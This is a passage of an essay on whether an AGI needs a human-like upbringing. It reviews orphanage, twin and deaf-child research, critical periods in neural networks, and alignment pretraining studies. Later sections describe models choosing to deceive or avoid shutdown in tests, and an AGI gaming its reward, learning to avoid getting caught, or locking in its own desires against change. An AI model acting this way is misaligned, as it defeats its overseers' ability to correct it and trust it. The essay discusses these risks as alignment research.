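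The two ingredients are harder to separate, because caregivers in the third home also treated children better than caregivers who had only had the training. Responding well to six familiar children may be easier than responding well to a dozen unfamiliar ones. In *Caregiver-child interaction, caregiver transitions, and group size as mediators*, Warner analysed data on 163 of the children at 11 to 19 months. The quality of interaction and the number of caregiver changes statistically accounted for the third home's advantage in attachment over the unchanged home, but group size did not. Warner suggests that stability may help mainly by supporting good interaction.

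In the third home, children who had spent at least nine months with a family before they entered started with social scores more than 15 points above those of children who had never had a family. Hawk and colleagues had expected children with family experience to do worse socially, because they had probably lost someone they were attached to. In the unchanged home these children had no such lead, although their social scores later held steady while those of the children without family experience declined. Perhaps family life had taught them how to rely on a caregiver, and only the third home gave them a caregiver they could rely on.

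Many of the benefits were no longer visible after the children moved to families. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* describes 135 children who spent an average of about 14 months in the homes. Children from the three homes differed greatly when they left, but nearly three years later their new parents' ratings showed fewer differences between the homes than the researchers had expected. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Importance of Loving Care within Children's Institutions*, parents did rate children from the two changed homes as less aggressive and less friendly with strangers. Overfriendliness also persisted among the British adoptees after their IQ had largely recovered.

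### Other children

Monkeys that grow up with playmates but no mother can become fairly sociable. The closest human case is a group of six Jewish orphans who had lived together in the Theresienstadt concentration camp almost from birth, with a succession of adults looking after them. They came to England at the age of three or four, and Anna Freud and Sophie Dann described them in 1951. The children were devoted to one another, shared food readily and could not bear to be apart. They were hostile to adults at first but gradually became attached to their new carers too. Other children seem able to provide some of the security that adults usually do. Van IJzendoorn (2008) mentions that siblings in a Greek children's home, where some toddlers had had more than 50 caregivers, also took comfort from each other's presence.

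In 1979, Wyndol Furman, Donald Rahe and Willard Hartup tried Harlow and Suomi's remedy for isolated monkeys on 24 withdrawn children at day-care centres. Some children had ten play sessions with a partner more than a year younger, some had ten with a partner their own age, and the rest had none. Those with younger partners became the most sociable with their classmates, perhaps because the younger children had let them take the lead. But all 24 children had families, so the experiment shows only what peers can add to other care. We can't infer from it whether a child with good parents and no playmates would grow up socially normal.

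### Conversation

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom know no sign language when the child is born. These children may have loving and stable families but very little conversation, so they provide a test of what conversation contributes.

To test whether children understand other minds, psychologists often tell them a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Most hearing children answer correctly by about age five. In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a test of this kind to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13 who used sign language, and about two thirds failed.

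Neither deafness nor trouble understanding the question about Sally explains the children's delay. In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight, partly with tasks that required very little language. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents were behind, even on the tasks with little language.

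Experience in adulthood can apparently still help people understand others' false beliefs. In the late 1970s, deaf children at a new school in Nicaragua began to create a sign language, which later pupils enriched. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first pupils, by then in their twenties, used fewer signs for thinking and knowing than younger signers did, and were worse at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the first pupils had learned more of these signs and did better on the test, though the study was small.

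Researchers disagree about what conversation contributes. Children may learn from it about thoughts they cannot see, or they may learn sentences such as "she thinks it is in the basket", which can be true even when "it is in the basket" is false. Schick and colleagues found that vocabulary and an understanding of such sentences each predicted success. On either view, a learner could care about people and still misjudge them because nobody had talked with it enough.

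### Why do ordinary families seem to matter so little?

Even if children need all this, twin and adoption studies mostly suggest that good parents do not produce noticeably different adults from mediocre ones. Behaviour geneticists divide the variation between people in a trait into three shares. A comes from genetic differences. C comes from the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children who grow up together more alike. E comes from everything else, including separate friends, illness, luck and measurement error.

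Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If homes make both kinds of twins equally alike, then

identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = A/2 + C

A + C + E = 1

Suppose that the correlation for sociability is 0.50 in identical twins and 0.27 in fraternal twins. The difference of 0.23 is half of the genetic share (A), so A is 0.46. The shared environment (C) is then 0.04 and the unshared environment (E) is 0.50. In *Heritability*, Byrnes summarises the usual result for adults in rich countries as about half genes, half unshared environment and almost no shared environment.

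The method can understate C if genes act in combination, because fraternal twins share far fewer gene combinations than individual genes. If the fraternal twins' correlation in the example were 0.20, C would come out at −0.10, but a share can't be negative. Adoption studies avoid this problem, and they also usually find that C is small, since adoptive siblings who grew up together are hardly more alike as adults than strangers.

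These shares describe only the variation that exists among the people in a study. In an invented example, growing up in an orphanage lowers a sociability score by 30 points, other causes give scores a standard deviation of 15, and siblings always grow up in the same place. If p is the proportion of children in orphanages, the variance that orphanages add is

p × (1 − p) × 30²

and the variance from other causes is 15², or 225.

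| Children in orphanages | Variance from orphanages | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | 225 | 50 per cent |

An orphanage harms a child equally in every row, but a twin study would make it look important only in the last. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* uses language to illustrate the same error. A child needs a family to learn to speak, but "almost any kind of family" will do. Since nearly everyone has had one, families explain almost none of the variation in whether people can speak.

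Byrnes accepts the rule of thumb that parents' choices have little effect on how their children turn out as adults, but he restricts it to reasonably common middle-class practices. He excludes extreme neglect, grinding poverty, and anything too new or too rare to have affected the families in twin studies. For example, children adopted from very poor countries into rich ones have higher IQs as adults than they would otherwise have had. An AGI's upbringing would be both new and rare, so twin studies give its designers little reason to think the details wouldn't matter.

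Some adult traits do depend on the shared environment, including religious affiliation, political party and accent. Byrnes attributes part of this to the options a child's family exposes them to. Someone who grew up in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most other people never consider living there. But nearly everyone discovers that they can be dishonest or vain, and Byrnes thinks that by adulthood people have tried such behaviour and kept it if it suited them. This holds only if they had the chance to try the alternatives. A child who has never had a reliable adult cannot learn what depending on one is like, so even on Byrnes's view we should expect deprivation to have larger effects than ordinary differences between homes.

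Antisocial behaviour is a partial exception too. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed 16 per cent of the variation in it to the shared environment. Many of the participants were children or adolescents, though, and the shared environment usually has more influence while people still live at home.

### Do parents treat each child differently?

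Critics object that C leaves out much of what parents do. If a mother is patient with one twin and harsh with the other, the effects count towards E. Such differences may be common. The behaviour geneticist Robert Plomin has summarised studies of how similarly parents treat two siblings. The correlation was about 0.7 when parents described their own treatment, but only about 0.2 when observers watched them.

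Byrnes replies that parents who neglect one child are still more likely than average to neglect another. Nearly all parents want their children to become happy and avoid addiction. If some parents were much better at achieving this, siblings should resemble each other more in these respects as adults, which would make C larger. He adds that researchers who measured differences in how parents treat siblings have not found clear effects on how the siblings turn out.

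Even when such differences correlate with outcomes, parents may be reacting to the child. Rebecca Waller and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in pairs of identical twins, the twin whom parents treated more harshly was more aggressive and callous. Genes could not explain the difference between the twins, but the more difficult twin could have provoked the harshness.

Byrnes's reply is an argument against the idea that some ordinary parents are generally much better than others at producing happy adults. The same treatment could still help one child and harm another, which would make upbringing important but hard to predict. The size of E also suggests that the result of a specification may be hard to predict. Identical twins begin with almost the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, yet their personalities correlate at only about 0.5. Measurement error accounts for some of the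 remaining difference, but probably not all of it.

### A threshold or a steady dose?

In 1992, the developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr offered a way to reconcile findings from orphanages with those from twin studies. She argued that evolution has prepared children for an "average expectable environment", a term she took from the psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann. For an infant, this includes protective caregivers and a surrounding social group. An older child also needs peers and opportunities to learn how to be an adult. In her view, children develop normally within this range of environments and differ mainly because of their genes, but development goes wrong outside it. She thought that ordinary parents do about as well as exceptional ones.

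Diana Baumrind replied in 1993 that the average expectable environment is not good enough. She objected that Scarr had left its limits vague, that many children live in conditions that are common but harmful, and that parents who believe they make no difference may try less hard. The vagueness is a serious problem because if an environment counts as normal whenever children develop normally in it, no result could contradict the theory. To be useful in a specification, the theory would have to state in advance how much of each ingredient is enough.

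Care might have a threshold effect, where too little causes harm and any amount above a certain level is equally good, or a steady effect, where each additional unit helps as much as the last. Problems rose sharply among British adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution, which favours a threshold. But McCall, in *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children*, points out that the length of stay at which problems rise depends on how bad the institution was. It is about six months for the harshest orphanages, 18 to 24 months for those that mainly lacked good personal care, and perhaps longer for better ones.

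One explanation is that lost care adds up. Suppose the harshest orphanages supply none of the attention an infant needs and milder ones supply two thirds. If a child can miss six months' worth without lasting harm, the limit would come after six months in the first kind and 18 months in the second. Harm should then keep increasing after the limit, but McCall reports that longer stays do not further raise the rate of problems. Perhaps by then every child who is vulnerable to a problem already has it. The rate would then level off even if the affected children kept getting worse.

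Systematic assessments of what institutions provide are rare (van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke, 2011), so researchers cannot yet plot how social development varies with the amount of care. Across three homes in St. Petersburg, all of them institutions, social development improved with each improvement in care. Twin studies suggest that further improvements make little difference once care reaches the level of ordinary families. The simplest curve that fits both results rises steeply at low levels of care and then flattens out.

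### How varied can an adequate childhood be?

An adequate childhood does not require one or two parents to provide all the care. In 1987, Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn described the Efe, foragers in the Ituri forest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At 18 weeks, Efe babies spent about 60 per cent of their time with people other than their mothers, and they had about 14 caretakers on average. A baby in an orphanage may have as many in a month or two, but an Efe baby's caretakers are relatives and neighbours who remain in its life, and its mother is never far away.

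Israeli kibbutzim provide a closer comparison. Infants slept at home on some kibbutzim and in a communal house on others, but both groups had similar care during the day. In the communal houses, women on a changing rota watched over many children at night and were slow to reach a crying one. Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported in 1994 that 80 per cent of the home sleepers were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of the communal sleepers. Each group had only about 25 infants, but the result suggests that even a child with devoted parents needs someone to respond to it at night.

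Conversation with babies varies even more. Robert LeVine and colleagues found that Gusii mothers in Kenya held their infants and soothed them quickly, but seldom talked or played with them. In a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten children under three and found that people spoke directly to them for only 3.6 minutes an hour. The children still babbled, spoke and combined words at about the usual ages. In the St. Petersburg homes before the changes, staff talked to children for 4.2 minutes an hour. The researchers measured speech differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the amount of speech addressed to children can hardly explain why the orphanages were inadequate. The Tseltal children also heard familiar people talking to one another all day.

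The anthropologist David Lancy argues that in most societies children learn largely by watching. Adults rarely teach young children or play with them, and many would find it odd. He described Kpelle children in Liberia playing on open ground within sight of working adults, imitating what they saw and gradually joining in. An experiment by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff in 2009 supports the idea that such children learn well by observation. A woman taught one child to make a toy while a brother or sister sat nearby. Children from traditional Mayan families in Guatemala paid more attention to their sibling's lesson than middle-class American children did, and a week later they needed less help to make the toy themselves.

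Lancy's evidence suggests that lessons, toys and parental play are not required. It does not show that watching is enough on its own, because the children he describes can also approach the person they are watching, and they live among people who feed, comfort and scold them and give them chores.

Experiments with recordings come closer to separating watching from interaction. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu gave nine-month-old American babies 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. The babies learned to tell apart two Mandarin speech sounds that English does not distinguish. Other babies who saw or heard the same material on recordings learned nothing measurable. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to two-year-olds in person, by video call, or with a recording of someone else's video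 call. The children learned from the person and the live call but not from the recording, in which the speaker's questions and pauses did not fit what they were doing. The obstacle may therefore be the lack of a responsive speaker rather than the screen. Anyone planning to teach an AGI from video would have to consider whether the AGI also needs someone to respond to it, though older children clearly learn a good deal from films.

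## Would an artificial learner have critical periods too?

Even if an AGI needs responsive company, it may not need it early. Artificial neural networks lack the myelin and perineuronal nets that help close critical periods in brains, yet some never fully recover from poor early training. Others show no critical period until researchers add a mechanism that limits later learning. Language models sometimes retain values better when trained on them early, but a little contrary training at the end can override earlier training. A designer could also decide when a system's desires stop changing, though Steven Byrnes sees serious dangers whether they stop or not.

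### Blurred pictures

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and continued for another 160 epochs, so every network saw the same number of sharp pictures.

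If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the trained network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp pictures. But networks whose blur ended later had also seen more of it. To separate timing from duration, which nobody could do with the children from Romania's orphanages, the researchers blurred the pictures for 40 epochs each time, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and late blur did little or no harm.

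The kind of deprivation also mattered. Networks that started with upside-down pictures or shuffled category names recovered quickly. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, even though noise contains no information about pictures. The researchers attribute this to blur teaching the network, falsely, that pictures have no fine detail. Similarly, a young songbird stops learning sooner if it hears an abnormal song than if it hears none.

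The critical period appeared even when the researchers kept the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the network, constant throughout training, though it lasted longer. Engineers often lower this rate as training goes on, which could by itself make a network less able to change later. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, to about a sixth of its original value after 60 epochs.

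Achille and colleagues looked for the cause with a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output depends on a weight. For a small change to one weight, roughly

change in output = Fisher information × (change in weight)²

The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the total. In normal networks, the middle layers did most of the processing. After a long period of blur, the top layers did most of it instead, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even once the pictures were sharp. The researchers concluded that the network had lost its ability to redistribute processing between layers. However, the total and the sensitivity to blur are only correlated, and the cause is easier to see in a simpler kind of network.

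### How an early lead shuts out a rival

In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) examines linear networks with two pathways, comparable to two eyes, whose outputs add together. The researchers temporarily stopped one pathway from learning and used equations to work out the effects.

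A two-layer example shows what happens. Suppose that the network should respond to some feature with a strength of 10, and call the two pathways' contributions A and B. Each contribution is the product of two weights, one per layer. If a pathway's two weights start out equal, the equations reduce to

growth of A = 2 × A × (10 − A − B)

growth of B = 2 × B × (10 − A − B)

in suitable units of time. The bracket is the error that remains. Both pathways need this error to learn from, and the stronger one uses it up faster. Once A has reached 9, a weak B grows at only about a tenth of the speed it would have if A were zero.

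While both pathways are learning, they grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them stays fixed. If both start at 0.01 and B cannot learn until A reaches 1, A is then 100 times as strong as B and remains so to the end. In a one-layer network, growth depends only on the remaining error, so both pathways gain equal amounts after the blockage and A's early lead hardly matters.

| When B cannot learn | Final A and B, one layer | Final A and B, two layers |
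|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| From the start until A reaches 1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 9.9 and 0.1 |
| After both have finished learning | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The learning rule is the same throughout, so this entrenchment happens without any mechanism that reduces plasticity. Kleinman and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in networks with more layers. When they also permanently removed one feature from the favoured pathway, the deprived pathway learned only that feature. R. W. Guillery reported a similar result in animals in 1972, after closing one eye and damaging a small part of the other eye's retina.

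In all these cases the two contributions still add up to 10, so the network gives the same answers whichever pathway wins. The difference matters only if the winning pathway's input becomes unavailable or misleading. For example, a learner might be able to predict reward either from people's smiles or from how well their lives are going. If only smiles were available early on, it might learn to rely on them. It would then seem considerate until it met someone who was smiling but in trouble. Training can reduce this dominance. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) found that networks were much more resilient if they also had to reconstruct one sensor's input from another's.

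A poor start can also make a linear network's answers worse. In the 2023 study, networks had to fill in the gaps in a 100-by-100 table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern. Deep networks that had first trained for a long time on a more complicated pattern made larger errors afterwards when they were given 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers, but not when they were given 3,000 or more. With little data, many answers fit, and the network's earlier training determines which one it reaches. An AGI might therefore overcome a bad start if its later experience were rich enough to rule out the wrong lessons.

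### Second languages and lost ones

People usually find it harder to master a second language after childhood. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in language models, which learn to predict words in text. Some models read German or Finnish first and English afterwards, while others read both languages mixed from the start. The amount of text in each language was the same.

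The models that started English late did as well as the others or better. They also forgot their first language almost completely once training on it stopped, whereas adults who emigrate seldom do. Training eight times longer on each language did not produce a human-like pattern either.

To get one, the researchers had to add a brake called elastic weight consolidation when English began. The model then had to minimise

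errors in English + λ × cost of changing weights that mattered for the first language

where Fisher information determines how much each weight matters and λ sets the strength of the brake. A strong brake preserved the first language and almost prevented the model from learning English. A moderate one preserved part of the first language and put a ceiling on English that further training could not raise.

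This refutes the idea that every successful learner must develop a critical period, but it is only weak evidence that the human one is inborn. The late starters had advantages that people lack. Their training ended with English alone, and they started English with a new optimiser, the procedure that sets the size of each adjustment. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that older simulations found entrenchment because their networks were tiny, while modern networks have spare capacity, as an AGI presumably would.

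Early experience left a trace in speech-recognition networks even without an added brake on plasticity. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another, imitating the experience of children adopted from abroad. Within 4,000 training steps of the switch, the networks did barely better on the first language than they would have on scrambled audio. They eventually became as good at the second language as networks trained only on that language. But when the researchers reintroduced the first language, these networks relearned it 14 per cent faster than other networks learned it for the first time. The trace was mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, and replacing those layers removed much of the advantage.

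These results are compatible if early experience mainly fixes the lower layers, which the higher layers build on. Blurred images lack the detail the lower layers learn from, but images with shuffled category names still have it. If social learning works the same way, an AGI that had learned to trust the wrong people might be fairly easy to correct, while one that had never seen faces clearly enough to tell expressions apart might be much harder to help. But nobody has tested this, and results from pictures and sounds may be a poor guide to social learning.

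### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also leave a network bad at learning anything new, even if nothing was wrong with its early experience. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In a 2024 Nature paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described it in networks that learned thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, and later tasks were no harder on average. In one case accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Many units no longer responded to anything, and the weights had grown large.

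*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes loss of plasticity from the critical periods in two-pathway linear networks. In those networks, one pathway takes over because experimenters disabled the other, whereas a network that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning even when all of it trains normally.

Systems that learn from reward have a related weakness. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues had a program controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated the program 100,000 times on those steps alone before normal training continued. Hundreds of thousands of steps later, it still had not learned to run. In another test, a new program learned well from the experience a failing one had collected, so the failing program evidently had suitable experience but could not use it.

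Several remedies work at least in part. Dohare's team kept networks learning by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the units that contributed least. Penalising large weights and adding small random changes also helped. Nikishin's team periodically reset part of the network and retrained it on stored experience. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* proposes building layers from sine and cosine waves, which keep responding where ordinary units can stop.

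An AGI that kept learning after release would probably need a remedy like this. But resetting units could erase values that seldom apply, because a unit that contributes little on ordinary days might matter in an emergency.

### Values that language models learn early or late

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers often end this stage with midtraining, which uses more carefully chosen text. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an assistant, and this is when developers usually teach it values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further training quickly erases behaviour learned in post-training, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. That would be a reason to teach values earlier.

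Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, making up about 1 per cent of it. They then gave models situations in which an AI could act safely or misbehave, for example by deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. On one set of questions, models trained without the extra documents chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for models trained with them. After both had gone through the same post-training and been told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

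But the documents did not have to come early. After post-training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that had seen a tenth as many, and only in an extra stage at the very end.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that began receiving safety material after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. Starting at 20 to 60 per cent often produced the safest models under ordinary text generation, but starting immediately was best when the researchers used a method that discards risky continuations. Models that started earlier also received more safety material, so timing and amount varied together, much as age and length of stay did in the orphanages.

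The best evidence that timing matters comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person moral comments to about a tenth of the documents, either throughout pretraining or only at the end. Both groups of models learned from the same comments, but those that saw them from the start chose the risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas less often, by 19 percentage points in larger models and about 4 in smaller ones. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, but the early group kept its advantage. The early group was no better at resisting users who tried to trick a model into giving harmful help.

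Later training can still have a very strong effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. During midtraining, the model was trained on the equivalent of many books about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. It then practised on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. If just 164 of the practice examples favoured profit over the charter, this figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

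The charter came late in pretraining, so the experiment does not show whether a few examples could also override values that a model had learned from the start. Minder and colleagues exposed their early models to chemistry, which did not contradict the models' values. A test with examples that did contradict those values would be more informative.

### From predicting text to pursuing reward

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AGI. It can update its beliefs about the world, as a person does on hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and it can update its desires, as a person does when they enjoy a new activity and want to do it again. Reading about kind AIs could teach a brain-like AGI how kind AIs behave without making it want to be kind. The two kinds of learning are harder to separate in a language model,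 where predicting what a kind assistant would write and acting as one can produce the same words.

Experiments on the timing of text may therefore reveal little about the timing of reward. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues did, and the earlier lessons had less effect after it than after practice with worked examples. In one model, having read about the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points after worked examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, even though the practice tasks never rewarded profit over the charter.

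The network in the blur experiment also received sharp pictures eventually, regardless of what it had learned. If an AGI avoided people because it had learned to dislike them, its early experience would have a larger effect than in a network that receives its training data in a fixed order. If it could not avoid people, the reward function would keep updating its desires, and the effect of its early experience might fade.

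### When should desires stop changing?

A designer could let an AGI keep learning about the world while switching off updates to its desires. Byrnes thinks this might prevent one kind of disaster but could lead to another.

If the updates continue, the AGI's desires fit its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an AGI might discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families and threatening them. AI researchers call this specification gaming: getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Byrnes calls desires over-sculpted when they fit a flawed reward function too closely.

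The simplest precaution would be to stop all updates to the AGI's desires after a set time, which would amount to a programmed critical period. This would work if the AGI learned what its designers intended before it learned to exploit the mistakes. Byrnes doubts it would learn in that order. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so he expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead people", which would leave no good time to stop the updates.

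Stopping the updates too soon leaves desires under-sculpted. They depend on what the AGI happened to experience first, and perhaps on chance, so the designers cannot predict them from the reward function. Byrnes considers this a relatively minor problem. He worries more about what happens when the AGI's concepts change. Suppose the designers make it want "human flourishing" and then switch off the updates. New technology might later create a situation that fits some parts of this concept but not others. A person would think about it from several angles and notice how he felt, drawing on his inborn social reactions. An AGI without such reactions might form a preference almost at random. It might also replace the concept with a new one that it did not care about.

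Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be, with predictions ranging from human extinction to a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. A commenter on his essay objects that current models can already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions from their training. The commenter also thinks much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct, and points out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting to slavery. If so, an AGI could learn much of what it needed from people, and which people it learned from would matter even more.

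An AGI might also stop the updates itself. Byrnes has never tried cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. An AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or it could alter its own code. Byrnes expects this by default, because a system that wants something to happen in the distant future has a reason to keep that desire. This would preserve bad desires as well as good ones. But an AGI would not inevitably do this, since people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

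Human social instincts may avoid part of the dilemma by pausing some learning according to the situation instead of the person's age. In Byrnes's account, the predictors that recognise thoughts about other people still work when nobody is there, but they stop learning. A person who could profit by betraying an absent friend therefore still feels bad about the friend's suffering, and does not gradually unlearn that feeling while the friend is away. A designer could copy this arrangement without choosing an age at which learning ends.

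It can also preserve mistakes. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for an expectation so strong that it outweighs the evidence against it. Someone with a phobia may meet thousands of harmless spiders and stay just as frightened, because the idea of a spider triggers fear and the brain takes that fear as confirmation. Overcoming the phobia may require carefully planned exposure. An AGI that had learned to react to people with alarm could get stuck in the same way, even if nobody had switched off its learning.

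## What training environment would an AGI with human-like social drives need?

A designer who had copied the human social drives would still have to surround the young AGI with people or substitutes for them. Researchers disagree about whether a loving upbringing would be essential, merely helpful or irrelevant, mostly because they make different assumptions about what is built into the AGI. Software could probably replace some of what a child needs, such as the faces and voices that trigger inborn reactions. Companions who can catch the AGI in a lie or mistake and challenge it are much harder to replace. And since no AGI will have had a human childhood in a human body, its designers cannot assume it will turn out well just because most people do.

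### Can a loving home make an AI kind?

People who are new to AI safety often suggest raising an AGI in a loving family. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They take the lever that makes it dematerialise and carry it back to their own ship, expecting it to work there. Kind parents are the lever, and the child's evolved brain is the machinery it controls. We overlook the brain's role because every child has one, whereas parents differ.

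Yudkowsky supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and trigger fur growth. Responding to the surroundings therefore takes more inborn machinery than doing the same thing everywhere. The response also need not copy the surroundings. Children who hear a jumble of half-formed languages go on to speak a creole with a full grammar that nobody taught them. Soviet indoctrination never produced selfless workers, because no known childhood brings out that kind of selflessness in humans. Yudkowsky concludes that programmers would find it easier to make an AI kind under all conditions than to make it kind only if its parents were.

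The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky answered that the way programmers had built the young AI would determine how that environment affected it.

His argument about complexity has an exception. As one commenter pointed out, a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply all but a few pairs. Similarly, a general learner can adjust to many environments without separate machinery for each. But what it learns to want still depends on its reward function, so this exception does not show that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough.

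Copying the human brain might be easier than finding a simpler design, even if the copy has more parts. Nobody knows how to write "be kind" directly into a system that has to learn its own concepts, but the brain is a working example of a system that develops kindness through experience.

### Drives first, then a family

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues proposed reverse-engineering the human social drives, installing them in an AGI, and then raising it among people. They argued that reasoning about an AI as if it were a person, which is usually a mistake, is appropriate for a system that copies the brain's essential computations. They also suggested that such a system might need social drives to become intelligent at all, as well as to be friendly. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to this plan, because the AGI would have the social drives for a family to act on.

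Herd has since come to doubt it. He now thinks that designers will probably fail to copy the drives, and that the result might be unsafe even if they succeeded, because people behave well only in a particular kind of society. In his view, some instigators of slavery and genocide may have been psychopaths, but many participants had ordinary social feelings. They persuaded themselves that the victims were not really human or had started the conflict, or they went along to protect their families. A commenter replied that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. But an AGI with Approval Reward would have one, consisting of whoever's approval it wanted.

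Other proposals rely more on upbringing. The AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper* uses Harlow's monkeys and the Romanian adoptees to argue that architecture alone will not make an AI socially aware. It proposes exploring the use of existing language models as surrogate parents. In "wake" phases, the language models would talk with the new model and show it things, and in "sleep" phases, the new model would absorb the experience. People would teach it directly once it could communicate.

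The white paper describes the adoptees as having grown up in isolation, although they had company all day. More importantly, the monkeys and children had the inborn drives of their species. Their histories show that these drives need company, but give no reason to think that company would make a system without them care about anyone. The institute wants its model to be curious and motivated, and it proposes an artificial version of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in self-control, to suppress behaviour that breaks norms, but a system with this control could still lack concern for others. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* (2024) similarly combines brain-inspired hardware with training modelled on child development.

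### Does training matter more than design?

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than what it is built from. He points out that accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors, because those features work. Values are built out of concepts, so he expects the need to perform well to limit which values an AI can have, too. If octopuses had invented today's AI, he reasons, they would first have needed computer factories and worldwide supply chains, so they would have learned to cooperate on a huge scale and would have reasonably human values.

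Viteri does not expect this process to keep people safe, because an AI could become able to destroy them before it needed to be wise. He therefore thinks alignment researchers should try to be good parents. The weakest step in his argument is from cooperation to human values, since a civilisation could cooperate perfectly in making paperclips. Viteri acknowledges this gap and leaves it for later work.

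Byrnes replied with counterexamples. A rock in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri said that he had meant an AI, Byrnes described a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. This program is an AI and has the same home as a human child, but it learns only chess. Children play with each other because a drive in their brains makes them want to.

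Viteri agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought a little would be enough. His AI would be a language model that receives observations, keeps a summary of its situation, chooses actions, and trains itself to predict what it observes. He expected it to learn to make its surroundings more predictable, and thought play with other models would help it do this.

Byrnes objected that a system trained to predict will produce whatever is most likely to come next. It would learn to ignore a hunger signal, if it had one, because its own hunger does not help it predict what people will say. Another commenter asked why a system that did seek predictability would not just break its own sensors. Viteri granted that his expectation might be wrong.

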